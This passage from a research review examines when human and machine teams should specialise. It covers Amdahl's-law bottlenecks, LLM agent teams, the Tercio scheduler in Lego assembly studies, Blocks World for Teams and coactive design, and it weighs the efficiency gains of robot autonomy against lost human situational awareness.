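*Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026) extended the research to people, with seven large experiments on pairs of people and pairs of software agents. The human pairs closely matched the predicted effects of bottlenecks, though they were new to the task and had to coordinate spontaneously. The agents, which had trained extensively, arrived at similar solutions. The study is under submission, and its abstract does not report sample sizes or how close the match was, so it is hard to say whether people follow the formula more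 closely than the agents in the small kitchens did.

Some differences between people and agents came from biases in how the training algorithm learns. The others arose because agents overcame a bottleneck through precise timing that human teams could not achieve.

The soup example shows why timing matters. Each cook needs the only pot for four minutes out of every ten. If the second cook starts five minutes after the first, they never need it at the same time, and together they finish two soups every ten minutes. That is as fast as with two pots, and faster than the specialists, who take six minutes per soup. Amdahl's law excludes this schedule because it treats subtasks as happening one after another, an assumption that Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge.

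The warehouse example from the beginning has the same problem. One bench serves both members, and picking and packing take three minutes each, so S = 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/1) = 1.33. One member working alone would need 240 minutes for forty orders, so the formula predicts 180 minutes for the generalists. They took 150, because one could pick while the other packed. The specialists were faster only because the generalists lost time changing jobs and queuing, and the formula includes neither delay.

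S may still be a reasonable guide for people, who arrive at the pot a little early or late. A robot could keep to a precise schedule, but it would probably lose much of that advantage when working with a person, since the pot is free on time only if the person also keeps to the schedule.

The results for pairs of people and pairs of agents also do not show how a mixed pair would behave. Seshia and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but significantly worse with a software model of human play. An agent may learn conventions that its partner does not know, such as always leaving the left pot for the other cook.

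People may also have preferences that an efficiency calculation leaves out. In *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* (2025), pairs dragged objects to one of two goals on a computer screen. They chose the closer goal even when this took the pair more effort, which suggests they were saving time and using distance as a rule of thumb. The results also supported earlier findings that people prefer to act together even when it is less efficient. A person might therefore keep helping a robot at a crowded pot when splitting up would be more efficient according to the formula.

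### Unequal skills

The formula assumes that all cooks are equally good at everything, which is rarely true of a person and a robot. Suppose a person takes two minutes to chop the vegetables for a soup and six to carry everything, while a robot takes six minutes to chop and two to carry. As generalists, each needs eight minutes per soup, so together they make fifteen an hour. If the person only chops and the robot only carries, they make thirty an hour, twice as many. But S is 2 because there is plenty of space for both and no bottleneck, so it gives no reason to specialise.

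*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) offers some evidence from teams of AI language models. On one software benchmark, a strong model working alone ran out of time in 12.8% of sessions and scored 73.1. When weaker models took over the reading, the team ran out of time in only 5.4% of sessions and scored 80.5. Splitting the work among only strong models caused more waiting, and those teams ran out of time in 23.2% of sessions and scored 63.0. The helpers were useful where they removed a bottleneck, which in this case was the strong model's time.

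A person who supervises AI agents can be a bottleneck in the same way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to such a team, treating human judgement on new problems as the sequential part and routine work as the part that many agents can share. If judgement takes up a fifth of the work, adding agents can make the whole job at most five times as fast. This limit follows from the model's assumptions, which its simulations were not meant to prove. The person could instead use the extra agents to do more routine work in the same time.

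The way a team is rewarded can also favour specialists, even when there is no shortage of pots or space. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* examines the rules that convert individual effort into task scores, and task scores into a team score. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. The larger effort on a task sets its score, and the lower task score becomes the team's score. Specialists who each put all their effort into a different task score 1, while generalists who split their effort evenly score 0.5. If efforts on a task are added together instead, both teams score 1.

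### The cost of coordinating

S cannot fall below 1, so by this formula an additional cook never slows a team down. Real teams can get slower as they grow, because members have to agree on who does what and may get in each other's way. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues measured some of these effects in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). They gave sets of twenty programming subtasks to teams of one to five copies of the same language model. In some sets most subtasks were independent, while in others most had to wait for earlier ones.

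When the researchers allocated the subtasks in advance, the teams' median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent. When agents chose their own subtasks, it was only 0.88 times. These agents overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before the prerequisites were finished. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed assignments. They also sent more messages, and the number grew with team size.

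Fixed assignments worked less well when one agent was slow, because no other agent could take over its work. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds per round with fixed assignments, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents chose their own tasks. Both kinds of team divided the subtasks among their members, so the experiment compares ways of assigning tasks rather than specialists with generalists. It used models from early 2026, and newer ones may coordinate better.

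Specialists can also create bottlenecks. In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) simulated a kitchen in which some cooks refused any task outside their speciality. When every cook did this, the team completed significantly fewer meals, and some cooks stood idle while others needed help. The losses were smaller when specialists actively looked for suitable work. In the Overcooked-AI experiments, an agent could always learn to do another task if its usual one ran out.

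In Panny and colleagues' simulation, easy communication helped cooks make more onion soup, because several could work on it at once. Steak has a fixed sequence of steps, and cooks made it faster when communication was difficult, because this discouraged others from joining where extra help wasn't useful. More contact between team members may therefore slow routine work, even if it leaves them better informed.

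### Why the kitchens cannot measure awareness

None of the Overcooked-AI experiments measured what an agent knew about its partner's work. They were also unsuited to detecting a loss of awareness, because both agents received the state of the entire grid at every step, including each other's position and the contents of every square. A specialist that never left the pot had the same current information as a generalist that walked around the whole kitchen, whereas a human specialist, like the packer at the bench, usually sees less.

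In Panny and colleagues' simulation, rigid specialists worked mainly with others in the same speciality, and the network of who worked with whom broke into separate groups. Information shared through working together would have trouble passing between these groups, but the researchers did not test whether the cooks lacked any information they needed.

The formula can therefore help estimate R in the break-even calculation, but not F, the extra time after a failure. It also helps identify when a manager needs to make that calculation. In the two-pot kitchen, generalists with equal skills are faster and stay in practice at both jobs, so there is no trade-off unless changing jobs or coordinating takes longer than the minute per soup they save. With one pot, specialists may save a minute per soup, and the manager has to weigh that against what happens when the cook at the pot drops out and the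 other has never made soup.

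## A robot that schedules an assembly team

Unlike the software cooks, people lose track of things, and an experimenter can ask them what they know. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) asked this of students who assembled Lego kits alongside a robot. They varied who assigned the jobs and found that participants knew less about their team's work when the robot assigned every job.

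This result is about autonomy. Whoever was in charge, the robot could only fetch parts, while each of the two people could fetch and build. How narrowly the work was divided may also have depended on who was in charge, but the researchers didn't report how specialised each person was.

### The Lego workshop

The team had three members: the participant, a human assistant played by an experimenter, and a wheeled research robot called a PR2. Each of the eight kits involved two tasks: fetching the parts from one of two stations and building them at one of two benches. Fetching meant going to the station, checking that the kit was complete and carrying it to the building area. When the robot fetched a kit, it made the trip but only simulated the check.

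Several rules imitated factory conditions. Only one team member could use a station at a time, because people sorting parts side by side might mix up their kits. The team had to finish building a kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, since a real factory may halt work in an area when parts are missing for too long. The team also had to complete one kit before fetching parts for another.

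Under manual control, the participant allocated every job. Under shared control, which the researchers call semi-autonomous, participants chose their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. Under autonomous control, the robot allocated everything. In all three conditions, the robot set the order of the jobs and its scheduling program texted people when to start, so even participants with manual control did not decide the timing.

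### How Tercio makes a schedule

*Fast Scheduling of Robot Teams Performing Tasks with Temporospatial Constraints* (Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah, 2018) describes the scheduling program, Tercio, in full. If three team members can fetch and two can build, the jobs for eight kits can be allocated in 3⁸ × 2⁸ ways, or about 1.7 million, and the jobs in each allocation can be done in many different orders. Tercio saves time by allocating the jobs first and then ordering them.

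To allocate the jobs, it uses an estimate of how long each member needs for each one. It looks for the allocation that gives the busiest member as little work as possible. If the participant has ten minutes of work and the assistant has four, the team can't finish in less than ten minutes. Moving a three-minute job from the participant to an equally fast assistant gives them seven minutes each, so the team might finish in seven. The 2018 version also tries to keep the total working time low, which favours giving a job to whoever does it fastest. (The text of the 2017 paper describes the first aim as making the smallest workload as large as possible, but the equation beside it minimises the largest.)

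To order the jobs, Tercio simulates the work from start to finish. At each moment, it lists the jobs that could begin and tries them in order of deadline, earliest first. For example, a kit that someone began to fetch seven minutes ago comes before one that someone began to fetch a minute ago. Tercio adds a job to the schedule only if starting it at that moment would not make another job miss its deadline or put two team members in the same place. Otherwise, it moves on to the next job on the list.

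Dividing the work evenly can still produce a slow schedule, for example if the assistant has to build several kits that the robot has not yet fetched. Tercio therefore rules out the allocation it has just tried and orders the jobs for the next best one. In the Lego experiments it did this 25 times and kept the best schedule. In the 2018 tests, most of its schedules were no more than 10% longer than the shortest possible one.

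Tercio also suited an experiment about authority. Under manual control, the researchers entered the participant's allocation and Tercio only ordered the jobs. Under shared control, they entered the participant's own jobs and Tercio assigned the rest. The doctoral thesis *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, 2017) also presents a scheduler that learns by watching experts, but every participant would have had to train it first.

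### Stopping the work after 200 seconds

The researchers randomly assigned twenty students, with an average age of 19.5, to the three conditions of the awareness experiment. Once the schedule was ready, participants had three minutes to study it before the team started work. About 200 seconds later, when each member had on average received at least one job, the experimenter stopped the work and handed out a questionnaire based on SAGAT, the freeze-probe test. Participants did not know questions were coming. The experiment ended with the questionnaire, so the questions could not affect how anyone worked.

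Participants had to state what each team member was doing, what each had just finished, everything each had completed, and who would do each of the remaining jobs. A fifth question asked who would do the remaining work if the robot were no longer available. This question was the closest to what a person needs to know when taking over, but the researchers did not report its scores. Participants also rated how well they thought they knew each of these things.

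The score is a count of errors. For each team member, the researchers added the jobs that the participant wrongly named to the jobs that the participant missed, and then they added up the results for all three members. Zero is a perfect score, and lower is better. They give this example:

| Team member | Correct answer | Participant's answer | Wrongly named | Missed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
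| Participant | Fetch B, build C1 | Fetch B, build A | Build A | Build C1 | 2 |
| Assistant | Fetch C1, build A | Fetch C1, build D, build G | Build D, build G | Build A | 3 |
| Robot | Nothing | Fetch E | Fetch E | – | 1 |

The team score is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The published calculation misprints the robot's error as "Build A" instead of "Fetch E", and the thesis repeats the misprint. The total is still correct.

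Under this rule, naming the wrong job for someone counts as two errors, one for the job named and one for the job missed, while leaving the answer blank counts as one. If all three members are busy with one job each, a participant who writes nothing has an error score of 3. A participant who gets two members right and names the wrong job for the third has an error score of 2.

### What the participants knew

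When asked about current actions, participants made an average of 2.13 errors if the robot had allocated the jobs and 0.67 if they had shared control, a statistically significant difference. Participants with manual control averaged 1.00, which did not differ significantly from either other group. Someone who named the wrong job for one of the three members would score about 2.13.

For all past actions, the average was 7.88 errors when the robot decided and 3.38 under manual control, again a significant difference. Shared control averaged 6.67, but its scores varied so much that it did not differ significantly from either of the other two. The researchers reported no significant differences for the action just finished or for future jobs.

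A score of 7.88 is surprisingly bad, because a blank answer would have scored about 6. In the group's earlier experiments, teams with a robot scheduler finished all sixteen jobs in about 520 seconds, and at that pace a team would have finished about six jobs when the experimenter stopped the work. Participants must have named many jobs that nobody had finished, or credited jobs to the wrong member. They may have paid little attention to what was happening in the room and tried to remember the schedule they had studied.

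Confidence followed a different pattern from accuracy. Participants with manual control were the most confident about current and past actions. Those who shared control made no more errors about current actions than those with manual control, and on average slightly fewer, yet they were significantly less confident. The confidence ratings alone would not have shown the benefit of sharing control. As with SART, the self-rating questionnaire, asking people how informed they feel is a poor substitute for checking their answers.

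Participants with manual control may have been better informed because they spent more time with the schedule, rather than because they made the decisions. All participants had three minutes to study the finished schedule, but those with manual control had already spent time working it out. In the earlier experiments, allocating every job took participants roughly three to five minutes. If it took as long this time, they spent about six to eight minutes with the plan, compared with three for participants whose robot did the planning. A group that studied the robot's schedule for equally long would have helped separate the effect of authority from that of time. If the extra time explains the difference, a manager could let the robot decide and keep people informed with a longer briefing.

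The sample was also very small, with twenty people in three conditions, or an average of six or seven in each. The researchers don't give the group sizes, and some of their statistical tests have degrees of freedom that would require 21 participants. With so few people, one or two inattentive students could change an average considerably, and the study could easily miss a real difference between manual and shared control.

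The number of comparisons adds to the uncertainty. Four questions and three pairs of conditions make twelve possible comparisons of accuracy, not counting those of confidence. For past actions, the researchers corrected for the three comparisons within that question, which lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0167. The result narrowly met this threshold (p = 0.0158), and the result for current actions (p = 0.014) would have met it too. Correcting for all twelve comparisons would have lowered the threshold to about 0.004, which neither result would have met.

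Still, the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, and the robot-controlled group did worst on both questions. Gombolay and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kaber and Endsley, who found lower awareness at higher levels of automation. Some loss of awareness is therefore fairly likely to be real. Its size is much less certain, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small study, and such differences often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment with more people.

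### What the robot's schedule saved

The efficiency figures come from other experiments. In 2014, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, had 24 people do nearly the same Lego task under all three kinds of control, in varying order. These teams worked until they had finished. The average times in seconds were:

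| | Robot decided | Shared control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the schedule | 30 | 108 | 315 |
| Assembling the kits | 520 | 564 | 582 |
| Total | 550 | 672 | 897 |

Compared with manual control, letting the robot decide saved 347 seconds, or 39% of the total time. Most of this, 285 seconds, was planning time. Assembly itself was only 62 seconds faster, about 11%. A factory that makes the same product every day can reuse a schedule, so it would save the planning time once and the 62 seconds on every run. A workshop that constantly reschedules would save planning time each time, though its staff would probably get faster at planning too. The study's participants each allocated jobs for the whole team only once, so they had no chance to practise.

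Practice made about as much difference as the choice of scheduler. Teams took an average of 585 seconds in their first run and 519 in their third. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions, so this improvement should not have favoured any one condition.

A longer paper with the same title, by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), reports this experiment again and adds another. In the added experiment, 24 participants worked with a human "co-leader" instead of the robot. The co-leader pretended to plan with pen and paper while Tercio made the actual schedule. Planning took 30 seconds when the co-leader appeared to do everything, 106 seconds when control was shared and 220 seconds under manual control. Assembly time again depended on who allocated the jobs. The savings therefore seem to come from handing the planning to a good scheduling program, whether or not a robot appears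 to run it.

No experiment has measured both speed and awareness in the same team. The awareness experiment stopped long before the work was done, so it has no makespan, and the efficiency experiments did not test what people knew. The participants and procedures also differed. Participants in the 2014 experiment were 27 years old on average and tried all three conditions, while the students in the awareness experiment tried only one and started with two kits already at the benches. Together, the results suggest that a robot scheduler makes a team faster and its members less informed, but they can't show whether the teams that gained the most time also lost the most awareness.

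Sharing control took 122 seconds longer than letting the robot decide. By the break-even formula, if something went wrong in one job out of ten, a better-informed participant would have to save 1,220 seconds per failure to make up for this, more than twice as long as the whole job took. If the schedule could be reused, only the 44 extra seconds of assembly would count, and the saving would have to be 440 seconds per failure. Nobody knows how much time awareness would save, because the researchers never tested how participants would recover when the robot failed.

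### What people preferred

Participants were more willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the jobs, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like shared control best. One participant called planning for three "a headache", but another found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Participants' idle time was not significantly related to which condition they preferred.

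Two further experiments in the 2017 paper looked at preferences and idle time. In the first, participants preferred a robot that gave them the kind of job they liked, which for 14 of the 18 was building. But this sometimes left them with less to do, and they tended to rate the team lower when it did. In the second, the researchers separately varied how well the jobs matched participants' preferences and how much work participants had, while keeping the makespan about the same. Participants gave better ratings when they had the jobs they liked and also when they were busy. When they had both, they were more convinced that the team had worked as fast as possible, although it was no faster. People can therefore misjudge a team's efficiency as well as their own awareness.

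Later studies found more support for letting people decide. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 participants make products with a robot. Either a support system allocated the jobs, participants could revise the system's allocation, or participants allocated the jobs themselves. Those who allocated the jobs themselves reported more autonomy and more control over the process, but also more mental effort. Participants were less satisfied when they had no influence over the allocation, and they preferred making or adapting it themselves.

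*Adaptive Task Sharing* (Schmidbauer, 2022) describes a method that gives workers this kind of influence. It offers several workable allocations rather than calculating a single best one, and the worker chooses among them. They can consider what they would like to learn or which job is easier on their back. EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022) reports that 25 workers who learned to share tasks with a robot this way liked making the decision and felt more competent and in control.

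The difference from the Lego experiments may arise because allocating sixteen jobs among three team members against the clock is much harder than choosing between a few workable plans. Choosing a ready-made plan might also reduce the time needed to keep people involved. But if participants in the Lego experiment remembered more because they had worked out the plan themselves, picking one from a list may help them much less.

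### Who should decide

In their 2015 paper, Gombolay and colleagues advised designers to give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. After the awareness experiment, they made this advice conditional. A person should keep the main authority if they will probably have to step in and change the allocation, or if poor performance by a poorly informed person would have serious consequences. The robot can have the authority if people are unlikely to have to step in, or if poor performance would have only minor consequences. The researchers consider shared control a suitable compromise for many applications.

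The rule contradicts itself when failures are rare but very harmful. It assigns the decision to the person because a failure would do so much harm, but also to the robot because the person will seldom have to step in. The break-even formula resolves this conflict by multiplying the chance of a failure by the harm that awareness would prevent.

The awareness scores only partly support shared control as a compromise. Participants who shared control knew what everyone was doing at that moment, but they made almost twice as many errors about past actions as participants with manual control, though the difference was not significant. A person who takes over from a robot that has just stopped may mainly need to know what it was carrying, but they need to know its past actions to work out which kits it has checked.

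A better display might keep people informed without giving them back the planning. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) describes a related experiment set in an imaginary collapsed building. A robot explores and finds places that need human help, and the participant goes to each one and solves a word puzzle. The division of work stays the same, but some participants see information about the robot overlaid on their surroundings, while others get equivalent information on a mobile device. Freeze-probe tests compare the two groups' situational awareness. A similar experiment in the Lego workshop could test whether participants who could see the robot's progress clearly would know as much as those who had planned the work themselves.

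## Blocks World for Teams: more autonomy with no shared information

Participants in the Lego workshop could watch the robot work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, studied people who could not see their partner, a software agent, and compared four levels of agent autonomy. As the agent's autonomy rose, participants found it less work to manage but harder to follow. Most thought their team did best one level below full autonomy.

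### Fetching blocks without seeing each other

The experiment used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. The map has a drop zone and nine rooms containing a random assortment of coloured blocks. The person and the agent each move a figure around the map and have to bring blocks to the drop zone in a given order, such as red, then blue, then yellow. They can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room they are in.

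Either partner can search for a block or deliver one, so the game does not make anyone specialise. The researchers varied the agent's autonomy:

| Level | What the person orders | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every single action, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Several actions at once, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
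| 3 | Finding or delivering a block of a certain colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieving the goal | Everything, including which colour to fetch |

At level 3, the agent searched the nearest room it had not yet searched. At level 4, it could finish the whole job alone, so its neglect tolerance was unlimited. At every level, the agent reported only that it had completed an assigned task. At level 4 that task was the entire job, so the report presumably came when nothing was left to coordinate.

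*RT4T*, a later paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues that describes the experiment again, explains how opacity arises. At levels 1 and 2, the person makes all the decisions and so knows them. At level 3, the person no longer knows which room the agent will search, and the agent chooses without knowing what the person has seen, so it may walk to a room that the person has just found empty. At level 4, the person also doesn't know which colour the agent is looking for.

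### Why the agent never made mistakes

A team with an autonomous machine may do badly because the machine is incompetent and the person trusts it too much. To rule this out, Johnson and colleagues programmed the agent to do every task efficiently and to remember perfectly where it had been and what it had seen. They gave it the most common strategy among human players so that people would find it easy to understand.

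A team can also do badly because the person directs every step of a machine that could manage by itself. To prevent this, participants could use only the most powerful commands available at each autonomy level. This left the burden of managing the agent and the agent's opacity to vary with autonomy. The researchers predicted that more autonomy would reduce the burden but increase opacity, and that at some point the harm from opacity would outweigh the benefit of the lighter burden. They therefore expected the team to perform best somewhere below full autonomy.

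The agent never failed, so the experiment did not measure F, the extra time after a failure. It tested whether poor awareness also slows routine work. The break-even calculation assumed that keeping people informed slows routine work. But if poorly informed partners routinely get in each other's way, better information could save time even when nothing fails, and the manager would have no trade-off to make.

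### Less burden, more opacity

The participants were 24 students at Delft University of Technology. After training, each played once at every level, then ranked the levels by how demanding the agent was to work with and by how aware they had been of what it was doing and would do next. As autonomy increased, burden fell and opacity rose, and both trends were highly significant. The number of commands also fell. Participants agreed more in their rankings of opacity than of burden. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the published test statistics correspond to agreement of about 0.69 on opacity and 0.48 on burden.

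Still, these rankings are self-reports from the end of the session. The researchers did not use a freeze-probe test, and a ranking can't show how much awareness fell. People who give no orders may also feel uninformed simply because they are not in charge.

The average completion time showed the predicted turning point, getting worse at the highest level, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of participants (20 of 24) were not fastest at level 4. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 75% would be expected to be fastest at one of the other three levels even if autonomy made no difference. Chance alone would produce a count of 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

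The researchers suspect that luck hid the effect. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical coordination error, such as both partners doing the same work, might add 30 seconds. If the 160 seconds is a standard deviation and a participant's runs vary independently, an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference between two levels would require roughly 450 participants. The experiment was therefore far too small to settle the question.

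The researchers also counted errors. Participants lost ten blocks by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order, including five at level 4 and three at level 1. Johnson and colleagues blame the heavy workload for the losses at level 1 and opacity for those at level 4, where a person might arrive with a red block just after the agent has delivered one. But if ten losses were spread randomly across the levels, a given level would get five or more of them about 8% of the time.

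Two other measures are clearer signs of poor coordination. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often at level 4 than at any other level. The partners also spent time holding blocks of the same colour, and this happened almost only at level 4. The team needed each colour once, so one partner's trip was wasted. The design partly guaranteed this second result, because the agent chose its own colour only at level 4.

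The agent's idle time fell sharply as its autonomy rose, but the team was no faster. It entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks as before.

When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose level 3 and 17% chose level 4. The level 3 agent was also the one they most wanted to play with again. Some said they could predict what it would do, or that it was automatic but left them in control. Others said it was a low burden, although level 4 required fewer commands. Keeping track of an agent that shares no information may also be a burden, which the number of commands doesn't measure.

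In the Lego workshop, by contrast, participants were most willing to work again with the robot that allocated every job. The difference may be because everyone in the workshop worked to a schedule made in advance, so people knew what the robot was supposed to do even when they had not decided it.

### A command is also a message

The experiment raised the agent's autonomy and reduced the person's information at the same time. A person who orders the agent to find a red block knows what it is looking for. At level 4 the person gave no such order, and the researchers deliberately put nothing in its place. The results therefore show the harm of not sharing information, which may be avoidable even when the agent is more autonomous. An agent that chose its own colours but announced each choice would be just as autonomous, and the person would know as much about its target as at level 3. Comparing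 this agent with the silent one would separate the effects of autonomy from those of missing information.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out all coordination may seem extreme in such a simple game, but they argue that many real systems are just as opaque. They cite a field study of scientists who worked with a remote robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands and were sometimes unsure why it had made a decision.

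The researchers want designers to consider interdependence when they first decide what a machine will do by itself, because adding coordination later may mean rebuilding how the machine makes decisions. They do not conclude that machines should have less autonomy.

### Making partners observable, predictable and directable

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned this advice into a method. They distinguish hard dependencies, where one partner can't do a job without the other, from soft ones, where help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. A robot that can't open doors has a hard dependency on someone who can. The dependencies in the blocks game are soft, since the level 4 agent could finish alone. Designers tend to concentrate on hard dependencies, but Johnson and colleagues observed that handling the soft ones well often distinguishes great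 teams from good ones.

To manage either kind, partners need three properties:

- *Observability* means that others can see the relevant parts of a partner's status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- *Predictability* means that others can rely on a partner's actions when they plan their own.
- *Directability* means that others can influence what a partner does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

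All three apply to people as well as machines. The aim is to have enough of each for the task, not as much as possible.

An *interdependence analysis* identifies how much is enough. The designer breaks the job into steps and lists what each step requires. For each requirement, the designer then rates how well one partner could meet it and whether another could help. The partner doing the step may be fully able, able but not perfectly reliable, able to contribute only part of what is needed, or unable. The helper may be indispensable, may improve reliability or speed, or may have nothing to offer. The designer repeats this with the roles exchanged. For a level 4 agent about to fetch a red block, the analysis might look like this:

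| Requirement | Agent, doing the step | Person, helping |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a colour that the person isn't already fetching | Not fully reliable | Can improve reliability |
| Choose a room that contains a red block | Able, by searching | Can make it faster |
| Enter the room without blocking the person | Not fully reliable | Can improve reliability |
| Recognise the block and pick it up | Able | Can't help |
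| Carry it to the drop zone | Able | Can't help |

For the first requirement, the agent must be able to observe what the person is fetching. It should announce its own choice before setting out, so that the person can predict where it is going, and the person must be able to redirect it to a different colour. For the second, the person needs a way to report seeing a red block, and the agent has to use that report. For the third, each needs to know which room the other is heading for. The last two requirements need no messages, so messages about the agent's walk to the drop zone would only add to the person's workload.

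Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot. For one task, picking up a hose, the team recorded a successful attempt as a script and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to check it while the script ran. After many failures, the team let the operator preview each step and run the steps one at a time. This added observability and predictability, but they were of limited use because an operator who spotted a bad grasp still had to abandon the attempt and make a new script. The team solved this by adding directability, which let the operator change, repeat or skip steps.

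The team came first out of 26 with 52 points, and the runner-up scored 39. However, a competition can't isolate the effect of a design method, because the teams also differed in software, skill and experience.

### Which messages help

When people can talk freely in the blocks game, they volunteer much of the information this analysis calls for. In *RT4T*, Johnson and colleagues had twelve people play in teams of two to eight. Typically, about 60% of their communication was updates on progress or block locations, although a team can finish the game without either. When the order of the blocks mattered little, players mainly told each other what they had seen and who should do what. As the ordering became more complex, they mainly shared progress updates. This fits the observation in Butchibabu (2016) that high-performing teams pass on information before anyone asks for it. But how often people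 send a message doesn't show how much time it saves.

*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) directly tested messages in which an agent explains its actions. Sixteen people each played two games with an agent that reported what it saw and did. In one of the games, the agent also gave its reasons. For example, it would say that it was going to room B3 to search for an orange block, rather than only that it was going there.

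The teams took about as long with reasons (596 seconds on average) as without (593 seconds; p = 0.95), but participants felt better informed with reasons. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of what the agent was doing at 6.1 with reasons and 5.1 without (p = 0.030). This was the only significant difference among four questions about understanding, and it would not be significant after correcting for the number of questions. Ten of the sixteen participants also said that the agent gave them too little information when it didn't give reasons, compared with one when it did.

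Harbers and colleagues suggest that reading the longer messages may have used up whatever time they saved, or that the game was so simple that people could guess the reasons. Both versions of the agent shared a great deal, so the experiment shows that adding reasons to the reports made little difference. Judging the silent agent would require knowing whether the reports themselves helped, which the experiment doesn't show.

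*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly found that people had a better impression of the collaboration, but did not perform significantly better, when an agent shared its inferences about which goals they might be pursuing than when it did not. The agent shared these inferences either automatically or on demand. However, they concerned the person's own goals, which the person presumably knew already, so a player in the blocks game would not have learned from them which colour the agent was about to fetch.

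The larger experiments comparing the sharing of what partners saw with the sharing of what they intended used only software agents. *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks* (Singh, Sonenberg and Miller, 2016) describes 1,440 simulated games in which agents shared knowledge of the world (such as which room had a red block), intentions (such as which block they meant to pick up), or both. The games also varied in how much the agents depended on each other.

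In one version, two agents had to deliver six blocks in order, the first three by one agent and the last three by the other. Sharing what they had seen shortened this game more than sharing intentions did. In another version, either agent could take any colour, but some blocks were so heavy that two agents had to lift them together. Sharing intentions generally helped more in that version, because it kept agents from duplicating work. It also became more useful in teams of four, where two agents shared each set of colours and could go after the same block.

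Earlier experiments had disagreed about which kind of message was better. According to Singh and colleagues, Wei, Hindriks and Jonker (2014), in *The Role of Communication in Coordination Protocols for Cooperative Robot Teams*, found that sharing knowledge of the world contributed more, while Harbers, van Riemsdijk and Jonker found that sharing intentions did. Singh and colleagues' own results suggest that the answer depends partly on whether team members can get in each other's way, and also on what the agents do with a message. Sending more messages sometimes made teams slower, because several agents would head for the same block as soon as one reported it. People might avoid that mistake, but they need time and attention to read messages.

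If these results carry over to people, dividing the work changes which messages a team needs. The person and the level 4 agent could both fetch any colour, so the most useful message would probably have been an intention, such as "fetching red". If the person had been responsible for the first half of the sequence and the agent for the second, they would not have needed that message to avoid fetching the same block. But each would still have passed through rooms containing blocks that only the other needed, and would have had little reason to mention them unless reporting them was part of the job.

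## A drone crew with a software pilot

Unlike the partners in the blocks game, members of a drone crew have to report to one another, because each does a separate job and needs facts that only the others have. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes experiments in which a software agent piloted a simulated drone with a human navigator and a human photographer. These crews scored about as well overall as crews of three inexperienced people, but they were less efficient at each target. Both did worse than crews whose pilot was an expert at asking for information and passing it on.

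All the crews divided the work in the same way, but they differed in how well the pilot flew and communicated. The experiments therefore don't compare specialists with generalists. They also aren't mainly about autonomy, because the software did a human pilot's job with no more authority than a human would have.

### What it takes to photograph a target

The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each target. The pilot controls the drone's heading, altitude and speed. The photographer knows which camera settings a target needs and whether the picture is good.

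Each photograph requires three steps, which the researchers call information, negotiation and feedback. Suppose the next target is a bridge. The navigator gives the pilot its location and the altitude limits there, 1,000 to 3,000 feet. The pilot and the photographer then agree on 2,000 feet and a speed that suits the camera. After taking a good picture, the photographer tells the other two so the pilot can fly on. If that message is late, the drone may linger at a target the crew has already photographed.

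Cooke and colleagues express the timing as a ratio. If I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback, the coordination score is

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

If the navigator's message comes 120 seconds before the feedback and the negotiation 60 seconds before it, κ is 2. A score below 1 means the pilot and photographer negotiated before they had the navigator's information. The score describes the order and spacing of the messages, and a higher one is not necessarily better.

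The crews sent these messages as text, partly because the software handled text better than speech. To see how typing affected performance, the researchers first had twenty all-human crews fly missions, half talking over an intercom and half typing. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open typed messages. The crews that talked scored higher in every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the crews that typed, those with shorter delays tended to perform better.

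### The software and what people believed about it

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and could handle misspellings. It still could not interpret everything people might type, so the researchers gave its partners templates for their messages.

In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the pilot scored 889 out of 1,000, above the human novices' average of about 765. With human partners, it averaged 608. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, but Carroll and colleagues saw a similar drop in the simulated kitchens, where agents did worse with partners unlike those they had trained with.

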